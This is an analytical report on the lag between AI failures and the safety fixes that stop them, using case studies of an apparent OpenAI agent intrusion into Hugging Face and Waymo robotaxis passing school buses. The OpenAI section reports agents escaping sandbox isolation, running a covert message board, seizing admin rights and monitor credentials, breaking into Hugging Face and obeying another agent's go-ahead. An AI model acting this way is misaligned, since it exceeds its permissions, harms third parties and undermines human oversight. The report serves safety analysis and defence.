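# How far AI safety controls trail the failures they should stop, and whether retraining or continuous adaptation closes the gap faster

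## What the update lag is and why fixed controls fall behind

The update lag of an AI safety control is the time between when a failure first occurs and when a control that stops it takes effect. Developers set most safety controls before releasing a system. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, decide which tools it may use, and add guardrails, which are separate checks that allow or block the system's inputs, outputs or actions. If the system then fails in a way nobody prepared for, the failure continues until someone notices it and builds, tests and deploys a fix.

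The delay matters more as AI systems come to act without a person approving each step. An AI agent can use tools over many steps, for example to run code or send email, and a company may run thousands of copies at once, all with the same weakness. Failures are common. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of 2025. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved a system that made errors, malfunctioned or gave biased output, by far the largest group. The database depends on press coverage, so its proportions partly reflect what journalists choose to report, and incident counts don't measure how long each failure lasted.

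### From first failure to working fix

Engineers who run ordinary online services already measure a similar interval. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a Google Cloud guide, divides an outage into the time until a person learns of it and the repair time from then until it no longer affects users. For AI controls, it helps to split the repair time further into diagnosis, building the fix, testing and rollout, because different things slow each stage.

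Detecting a failure can take longer than all the steps that follow. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set disabled people's home care hours, many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained throughout, but Hoffmann recounts that neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

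The next step is diagnosis, in which someone decides whether an alert marks a real failure, and of what kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant at workshops held by the US standards agency NIST in 2025 complained that it was unclear what anyone planned to do once a monitor had flagged an anomaly. Cisco, which sells guardrails, has a set procedure, described in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025). A nightly program collects the past day's research papers and security reports, scores each attack for priority, and sends those with high scores to a queue for human analysts. An attack published just after the nightly run can therefore wait most of a day before anyone looks at it, unless an analyst adds it by hand.

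For the remaining stages, Cisco has a fast route and a slow one. On the fast route, an analyst writes a signature, a text pattern that matches the characteristic wording of an attack. Engineers scan the signature against a large store of past prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones, try it in a staging environment, and release it to customers gradually. A signature can go out quickly because its effect is easy to predict, but it catches little beyond the pattern it was written for. The slow route is a retrained detection model, which generalises better but takes several days to weeks to release, so the signature provides protection in the meantime. A retrained model may start blocking inputs that its predecessor let through, which can break a customer's work. Engineers therefore compare the two versions on stored prompts and run the new one in shadow mode (on live traffic, without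 its decisions taking effect) before moving customers to it.

Approvals add further delay. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis, describes a chat monitor whose operators have decided to change what it looks for. The monitor misses the messages they now want to catch until testing, deployment cycles and sign-off are complete. The scenario is hypothetical and includes no measured delay, though the Cisco procedure shows that its technical half is realistic.

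Software can now do the building stage in about a minute. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives agents a routine borrowed from incident response in computer security. After each use of a tool, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred. If so, it contains the damage, undoes what it can, and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. In simulated tasks, writing the rule took about 36 seconds for agents using a web browser and 94 seconds for agents handling simulated objects. These times leave out much of the work of detection, because people had already written descriptions of what counts as an incident, based on the risk categories in the test sets. The system raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the agents failed 32 of them for other reasons. New rules also take effect without a separate testing stage.

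The lag can end before the final repair is ready. Sachto points out that rolling back to an earlier release often relieves users much faster than shipping a corrected one. The equivalent for an agent is to withdraw one of its permissions or pause it.

The lag is hard to measure because the first occurrence of a failure may go unnoticed. The measurement then starts too late, and the published lag is too short. Averages across incidents also mislead. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulation and statistical analysis to show that mean time to recovery is a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends, so individual cases with dates are more useful than a company's average.

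### What changes, and what sets off the change

Ways of updating a control differ in what they change and what triggers the change. An update can change the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training, which its behaviour depends on), a memory it consults, its standing instructions, or its permissions. The trigger can be a batch of failures collected over time or each event as it happens.

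Retraining means training a model's weights on a collected set of failures, then testing and releasing a new version. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, targeted dataset. The known danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. Continuous adaptation means changing a control while it is in service, as inputs or reports arrive, without a full retraining round. Often a guardrail's weights stay fixed and only its policy memory changes, which is a store of written rules or past cases that the guardrail uses to make decisions.

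The two questions are independent of each other, as some simple illustrations show:

| What changes | After a collected batch | After a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining on a month of recorded failures | A short fine-tuning run when one unfamiliar input arrives |
| Memory | Rewriting the stored rules from accumulated user reports | Storing one new rule after one incident, as in AIR |
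| Instructions | A revised set of instructions with the next release | A warning added on the day of a report |
| Permissions | Narrower access to tools after a periodic review | Cutting off an agent's email after one bad message |

Developers need to test updates even when they leave the model's weights unchanged. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats changes to instructions, tool descriptions and memory as updates that can bring old failures back. It recommends testing every change against a growing collection of past incidents and trying it on a small share of traffic, with automatic reversal if things go wrong. These precautions slow every update, including helpful ones, so the survey suggests strict release rules for high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

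### Why controls fixed before release trail failures

Nobody can list every harmful situation in advance. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense got around some models' safety training. Wide use makes this worse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 actions, a test of 1,000 actions has about a 1% chance of showing it. A fleet of agents that takes 60,000 actions an hour will produce it, on average, after an hour and forty minutes.

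Some rare failures can be predicted. Jones and colleagues estimated the small probability that each test query draws out a given bad behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to a much larger number of queries. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. With such a forecast, a developer can fix a weakness before it first causes a failure, which reduces the lag to zero. But the developer has to know which behaviour to look for, and the method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries.

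That assumption often fails, partly because acceptable behaviour depends on local rules. A message about a client may be routine between two colleagues but a breach of confidence between two others. A fixed guardrail can miss such a breach and also block ordinary work. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot fully write down these norms beforehand, and its guardrail learns rules from user reports without retraining.

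Attackers change methods on purpose. Some write jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. New techniques are frequently unlike the model's training data (out-of-distribution), and Swanda and colleagues report that detection models often misclassify such inputs. Hoffmann notes that defences against a specific attack often fail against similar attacks of the same class. Fixed controls do improve from one release to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling, though it remains relatively high.

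Test conditions also differ from actual use. Pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently elsewhere. Rao and colleagues cite this among their reasons for monitoring models after release. Tests can miss failures even when a model doesn't change its behavior because it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as confirming false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

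Updates are also slow because they depend on people. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manual update cycle at the security company Sangfor took 40 to 90 hours per threat before the company automated most of it. Human monitoring is hard to scale up as fast as a rapid rollout. Developers also have a reason to hesitate before repairing a released model, because a single model may underlie applications in many industries and a repair can disrupt all of them.

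*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "control lag" for when consequential changes to a deployed system typically come faster than its operators can assess and respond to each one. A new tool or a larger fleet can then be in use before the matching safeguard is ready. Safeguards won't necessarily fail as a result, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready.

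### What a lag costs

A simple model puts the delay and the quality of the fix into one sum:

Harm = failure rate × harm per failure × [lag + (1 − coverage) × remaining time]

Coverage is the share of a failure's future cases that an update stops, including variants that were not used to build it. During the lag, every case does its full harm. After the update, only the cases it doesn't cover still do harm, until the threat ends or a better fix arrives.

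The model resembles an earlier one from reliability engineering. Brown's *Know thy enemy* estimates the yearly loss from a fault in an online service by adding the time to detect it to the time to repair it, then multiplying the sum by the number of occurrences a year and the share of users affected. This formula assumes that a repair stops the fault completely until it recurs. A new AI safety control seldom stops a failure completely, so the model in this report adds a term for coverage. Brown also warns against mistaking concrete numbers for precise ones, and recommends aiming for estimates within a factor of ten.

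A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and 1 action in 100,000 fails in a harmful way. That makes 0.6 failures an hour, or 432 over a 720-hour month if nobody intervenes. The company can take 2 hours to write a rule that covers 80% of cases, or 16 hours to retrain its guardrail to cover 98%.

| Response | Failures before any fix | Failures after it | Total for the month |
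|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule only (2 hours, 80%) | 1.2 | 86.2 | about 87 |
| Retrained guardrail only (16 hours, 98%) | 9.6 | 8.4 | about 18 |
| Quick rule, then retrained guardrail | 1.2 | 10.1 | about 11 |

The retrained guardrail does far better despite arriving 14 hours later, because the gaps in the quick rule stay open for the rest of the month. To match it, the quick rule would need about 96% coverage. Using both is best, since the rule prevents about seven failures during retraining. The relative importance of speed and coverage depends on how long the threat lasts. If the attackers gave up after one day, the quick rule alone would leave about 4 failures and the retrained guardrail alone about 10. The two would leave the same number if the attacks lasted roughly 78 hours.

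The model leaves out false refusals, which are legitimate requests or actions that a control wrongly blocks. Pausing every agent would therefore count as perfect coverage, even though it would block every legitimate action. Suppose the quick rule blocks 1 harmless action in 1,000. At 60,000 actions an hour, it would cause 60 false refusals an hour, or some 43,000 by the end of the month, while preventing about 345 failures. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily a user can appeal.

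Researchers often combine both kinds of error into one score, F1, which runs from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) and falls when a guardrail misses harmful cases or blocks harmless ones. It equals twice the number of harmful cases caught, divided by the sum of that same figure, the harmful cases missed and the harmless cases blocked. The score depends heavily on the proportion of harmful cases. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, the quick rule would score about 0.89. On the company's real traffic, where harmful actions are extremely rare, the same rule would score about 0.02. A high F1 on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how many people a guardrail will obstruct.

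The example also assumes a constant failure rate, but some failure rates rise over time. Attackers copy methods that work, and an agent's early error can corrupt the material it uses later. If the failure rate in the example doubled every eight hours, about 21 failures would occur before the 16-hour fix, up from 9.6, while the number before the 2-hour fix would rise only from 1.2 to 1.3. This growth makes a fast fix more valuable, even if it is a stopgap with poor coverage.

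Some failures are too severe to allow any lag. At 0.6 failures an hour, the chance of at least one in the first two hours is about 70% if failures occur independently, so even the quick rule would probably come too late. In 18 of the 25 risk categories that Xiao and colleagues used to test coding agents, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, the harm was irreversible, and the system could only prevent a repeat. Where even one such failure would be intolerable, the control must be in place before the agent starts work, for instance by withholding permission for the action or requiring a person to approve it.

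## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its newest models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it relied on isolation to prevent harm. Over several weeks, the agents got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the exercises.

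Few AI failures are documented as precisely as this one. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates many events to the minute, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records and the agents' logs. Times below are in UTC.

### Eight weeks of delays

Agents first reached the internet by an unapproved route on May 26. An internal team noticed at around the same time, and it also saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to contact each other. The first post there dated from May 12. The team therefore detected the internet access quickly, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late August, the company was still reviewing why.

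A security tool raised a second warning on June 27. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but they misjudged how serious it was and advised that the test did not need to stop. The evening before the alert, agents had gained administrator rights over a shared software service. They kept using those rights until July 4, when their activity overloaded the service and took it down.

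The outage finally prompted OpenAI to open a security incident on July 5. Less than five and a half hours later, it had a rebuilt service running with tighter controls. (The company's blog lists the rebuild under July 8, but the technical report puts it at 01:16 on July 6.) Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8.

This time nobody at OpenAI noticed for eleven and a half days. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out. The last action it recovered took place on the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

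OpenAI's own alarm, on July 19, was about the agents' activity inside its network. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Both companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part on July 21.

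| Interval | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| First unapproved internet access until a team noticed (late May) | very short | Detection |
| The team's observation until a security incident (late May to July 5) | about 40 days | Diagnosis and escalation |
| Incident opened until the rebuilt service ran (July 5 to 6) | 5 hours 26 minutes | Building and rollout |
| Internet access regained until OpenAI's alert (July 8 to 19) | 11.5 days | Detection |
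| Hugging Face entered until the last recovered action (July 11 to 13) | 2.4 days | Detection and containment by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's alert until it began stopping tests (July 19) | 5 hours 34 minutes | Diagnosis and containment |
| OpenAI's alert until the link with Hugging Face (July 19 to 20) | about a day | Diagnosis |
| The link until public disclosure (July 20 to 21) | about a day | Disclosure, which is not part of the update lag |

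OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all on July 20, about 55 days after the first unapproved internet access. Building and installing the July repair took less than half a percent of that time. Staffing may have contributed to the rest of the delay, since the break-in and OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends.

During the five and a half hours on July 19, while responders investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They also took control of the machine running their sandbox. A slow response can therefore give agents time to compromise the tools responders rely on.

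### What the first repair left open

The repair of July 5 and 6 fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, removed the shared credential they had misused and limited the requests they could make. It stopped three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6 and efforts to regain administrator rights on July 9. But agents found other flaws, some previously unknown, and had administrator rights again by July 13. In the cost model's terms, the repair had good coverage of the exact failure responders had seen but poor coverage of its variants.

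The wider causes were still present when testing resumed. One was the test itself, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 exercises, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Another was that OpenAI had trained the model chiefly responsible, an internal research model it never meant to release, to be unusually persistent. The longer agents worked on an exercise, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

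Training had also reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to this model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Some had earned rewards for solutions they reached this way. Part of the training also took place while the message board and the unapproved internet access were available. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July. If it did, the delay after the May warning left a security hole open for six weeks and also let the model keep learning to exploit it. Rebuilding a software service on July 6 could not reverse what the model had already learned.

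OpenAI has since turned to retraining the model. It is expanding training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The exercises address what happened during the break-in, when one agent paused because it doubted that attacking Hugging Face was allowed, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

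### What an hour of delay cost

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, in a passage reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Over those 107.8 hours, the agents averaged about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The true number may be higher, since the count includes only what investigators could recover.

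The average hides a very uneven week. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 |

On July 9 and 10, OpenAI's agents were scouting and working through other companies' systems. On July 11 they got into Hugging Face, averaging one action every 11 seconds that day. Stopping them by the end of July 10 would have prevented the break-in and 72% of their actions, about 12,700. OpenAI had about 72 hours to do so, counting from when the agents regained internet access.

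Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, so they can't each be counted as a unit of harm. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's reconstruction, told the magazine that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it ran the command as a simulation. The damage came from a small number of successful attempts, each of which made others possible. The time agents needed to move from one level of access to the next is therefore probably a better guide to harm than the hourly rate of actions. They went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A team that left alerts from July 11 until the next working day would have responded after the worst was over.

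According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped to flag the intrusion. Other AI agents then analysed the attack log in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. Investigators had first sent the attackers' commands to commercial AI models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. These false refusals delayed the diagnosis of a live security incident, and the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

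### Monitors that were not running on these tests

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They covered many training runs and most of the coding work that staff gave to agents, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI later found that, if its monitoring system had been running on them, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

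The finding concerns the system OpenAI used in late August. By then the company had used its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result partly reflects hindsight and doesn't describe the system it had in July. OpenAI also gave no false alarm rate, and staff will soon ignore a monitor that pages them constantly. Even a correct alert stops nothing unless staff act on it, and the people who received the June 27 alert let the test continue, though they were the right people to reach.

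Even so, more than a day is a large margin. On July 19, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. At that speed, paging them a day before the breach would have left plenty of time.

Other controls were available. In a later OpenAI test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI examined. These experiments are preliminary, and customer safeguards would have defeated part of the purpose of a test meant to measure full hacking ability. The monitors would have avoided this problem because they could have run without changing how the agents worked.

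### Stopping first, repairing later

OpenAI's new rules mostly concern how fast someone can stop an agent. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff who are paged then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

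This reverses the default of June 27, when the test kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. If both steps took their full half hour, agents working at the average pace of the July attack would make about 160 more attempts, or 320 at the pace of July 11. The rule might not have changed the outcome in June, however, because the staff on call thought the alert was accurate but the activity acceptable. OpenAI is also writing criteria for which kinds of behaviour require escalation, and these would apply more directly to that kind of mistake.

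In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the mechanism. Every job registers and receives an identification number, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. After a person or a monitor orders a stop, the software refuses the job's requests, though the job's own code may keep running. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the system stores permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room fails, models in frontier research produce no output until it recovers.

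The July agents would have made one or two attempts on average in 35 seconds. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when the order to stop arrives. The weeks lost in May and June and the eleven days lost in July came before any such order. OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many stops were false alarms.

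Stopping a job doesn't fix the underlying weakness, but it gives developers as long as they need to repair it before restarting. OpenAI has done this twice on a large scale. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration mistake. A monitor detected the access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1. Training resumed without any live internet connection, a policy that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms.

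The September failure suggests that the earlier repairs had not removed the wider problem, though detection worked much better. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring uses about 20% of computing power. The article describes this both as a fifth of a cluster and as 20% on top of development costs, which are slightly different amounts. Either is a large overhead, and it recurs every day whether or not an agent misbehaves.

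Many companies that use agents could not stop one quickly. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, only 17.5% of whom said they could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly. Most would have to intervene manually or take the whole application offline. Half had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the previous year. Salt Labs, which conducted the survey, belongs to a company that sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, whether a company can stop an agent automatically is less open to interpretation than whether it suspects an unauthorised action.

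### Neglect or a failure to adapt

A sceptic could say that this has little to do with adapting controls to new failures. OpenAI ran skilled hacking agents with reduced safeguards, gave them a shared credential, left its monitors off and took no effective action on two warnings, all of which any security auditor would object to. Experts interviewed for IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?* blamed relaxed security controls for incidents of this kind, and CPO Magazine says the public was alarmed partly by the apparently slack attitude to monitoring at several AI developers. OpenAI concedes some of this, accepting that early signals could have prompted an earlier response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

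The sceptic is right about the weeks before July 5. Nobody needed a new technique to act on the May observation or to halt a test on June 27. Even the fastest retraining would not have helped while the people who could order it did not know there was a problem.

The argument is weaker after July 5. Responders found the weakness and closed it within hours, as good security practice requires, but the fix held for two days. The agents kept searching for routes that nobody had thought to close, and shared what they found. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

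A failure caused by neglect still falls within the subject of update lag, because a warning that stays with one team extends the lag just as much as a slow training run does. However, the sceptic's argument does rule out using this incident as evidence for one way of updating over another. OpenAI already had a promising control and needed to extend it to a new setting, which comes before any choice between retraining and continuous adaptation.

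### Disclosure in other agent incidents

OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it. Other incidents took much longer to become public. Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. As of October 30, 2026, it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

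Two cases reported in September show such delays. An OpenAI agent had accessed files in Australia's Medicare statistics database, starting in March or earlier. According to AI Central's newsletter *The Tireless Threat*, OpenAI told the Australian authorities on September 10, three months after detecting the activity. On September 18, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test in May.

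The median depends on which event counts as the start of an incident. For the Hugging Face case, the time to public disclosure is 10 days if the first action was the entry on July 11, 56 days if it was the unapproved internet access of May 26, and 70 days if it was the first message-board post. The ledger also omits failures that companies never disclose and recent ones they had not yet disclosed by October, so the typical delay is probably longer than the published median.

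A company can disclose an incident before or after it finishes the repair. Hugging Face had closed the flaws and replaced the affected credentials by the time it published its notice. OpenAI disclosed the incident while it was still shutting down copies of the research model, the last of which it found on July 29. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is long, but that the right interval depends partly on how much time a company needs to fix the flaw. A legal reporting deadline could lead to earlier disclosure without speeding up the fix. The ledger offers little help in judging the fixes, because companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of the incidents.

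## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Cameras that Waymo did not control recorded its failure on city streets, whereas the public learned of OpenAI's failure when the companies involved chose to disclose it. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. During 2025, some of them drove past school buses that had stopped for children with red lights flashing and a stop arm extended, which is illegal in all 50 states. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on the city's school buses recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14. Waymo installed a repair that November, but the violations continued. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the repair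 was adequate.

### An update that introduced the fault

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its driving software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

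Waymo's own monitoring found the first event it traced to this fault, which took place on September 22. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its far side, near children who were getting off. A news report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an inquiry on October 17, which the agency describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By then Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in such events. On October 30 a company safety committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between November 5 and 17.

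By this account, the update lag was 56 days. Detecting and diagnosing the problem and writing the new software took 38 days, validation about 6 and the rollout 12. Waymo decided on the recall afterwards, on December 2, and filed it on December 10. The recall formally recorded an update that every affected car already had and that no regulator had approved in advance. It involved no second repair, so violations "after the recall" are not evidence that one failed.

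The 56 days cover only the fault that Waymo diagnosed. Waymo linked 12 citations to that fault, the earliest from September 25, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations fell outside the diagnosis. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If the failure includes every case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, it lasted about seven months, from August 2025 to March 2026.

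### One fault in three thousand cars

All 3,067 cars in the recall had the fault, because they ran the same software. NHTSA had only one incident on file when it opened its inquiry, but judged others likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo's cars drove some 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the rollout.

A weakness shared across Waymo's fleet can quickly cause repeated failures in other situations too. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Seven human drivers might make the same mistake on one day, but normally not because of a single cause that one engineer could remove.

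Fines also work differently on a fleet than on human drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that 98% of drivers cited for passing the district's buses do not do it again. A ticketed driver can change their behaviour the next morning, but Waymo's cars keep driving the same way until engineers release new software. "The Waymos were not learning," a school district official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison is slightly imperfect because the repeat offences may have involved different cars, but the software is the better unit for judging them because it drives every car.

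One update can repair every car, and Waymo could have sent the hotfix to the whole fleet at once, which would have shortened the lag by up to 12 days. Five of Austin's violations fell in this period, according to the letter Austin ISD sent to Waymo on November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Waymo had written on November 5 that the software updates were in place, so the district took the five violations as proof that the update did not work. But all 19 recorded violations took place by November 14, when some cars were still waiting for the update. Waymo's letter was premature, and the five violations are weak evidence of the repair's quality. A gradual rollout also limits the harm a flawed update can do, and the flawed August release had reached the whole fleet.

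### Violations after the rollout

Later violations are better evidence. On December 1, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On December 19, another slowed but didn't fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports 22 violations by then, with children visible in seven of the videos. Two more violations followed on January 12 and 14.

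School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Austin's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January. That works out to about 1.5 a week before the rollout ended and about 0.6 a week in the eight weeks after it (five violations), a fall of about 60%. If three of those eight weeks were school holidays, the fall was only about a third. Five violations are too few for a precise estimate, and they fit both Waymo's claim of "material improvement" and a repair that missed a large share of cases.

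The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, began its own investigation in January. It later added a March 25 violation to that investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

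The regulator's statement is hard to reconcile with Austin's published count, in which most violations came before the update. NHTSA may hold unpublished reports from Waymo or other cities. It may also have left out some early cases, since its summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district and keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Even if most incidents came after November 17, their rate could still have fallen, because the period after the update was much longer than the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the rollout.

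Waymo's claim has a similar weakness. Its months without citations include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also usually depend on cameras. Every Austin school bus carries several, but a district without bus cameras could easily miss the same behaviour.

### What the repair left uncovered

The hotfix was meant to keep the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped when a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo described the change only in these general terms, so it is unclear whether engineers retrained a model or rewrote a rule. Either way, the change helps only if the car recognizes that the bus's signals are active.

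On January 12 that step failed because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) reconstructs the event from video. Just before 8 a.m., the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the company's remote assistance service the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

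No change to the driving software's priorities would have prevented this. Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "No", or stop the car from acting on one while its sensors detect flashing lights. NHTSA had seen that remote assistance might matter, and in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, it asked Waymo what part remote staff played and on what grounds a car could pass a stopped school bus.

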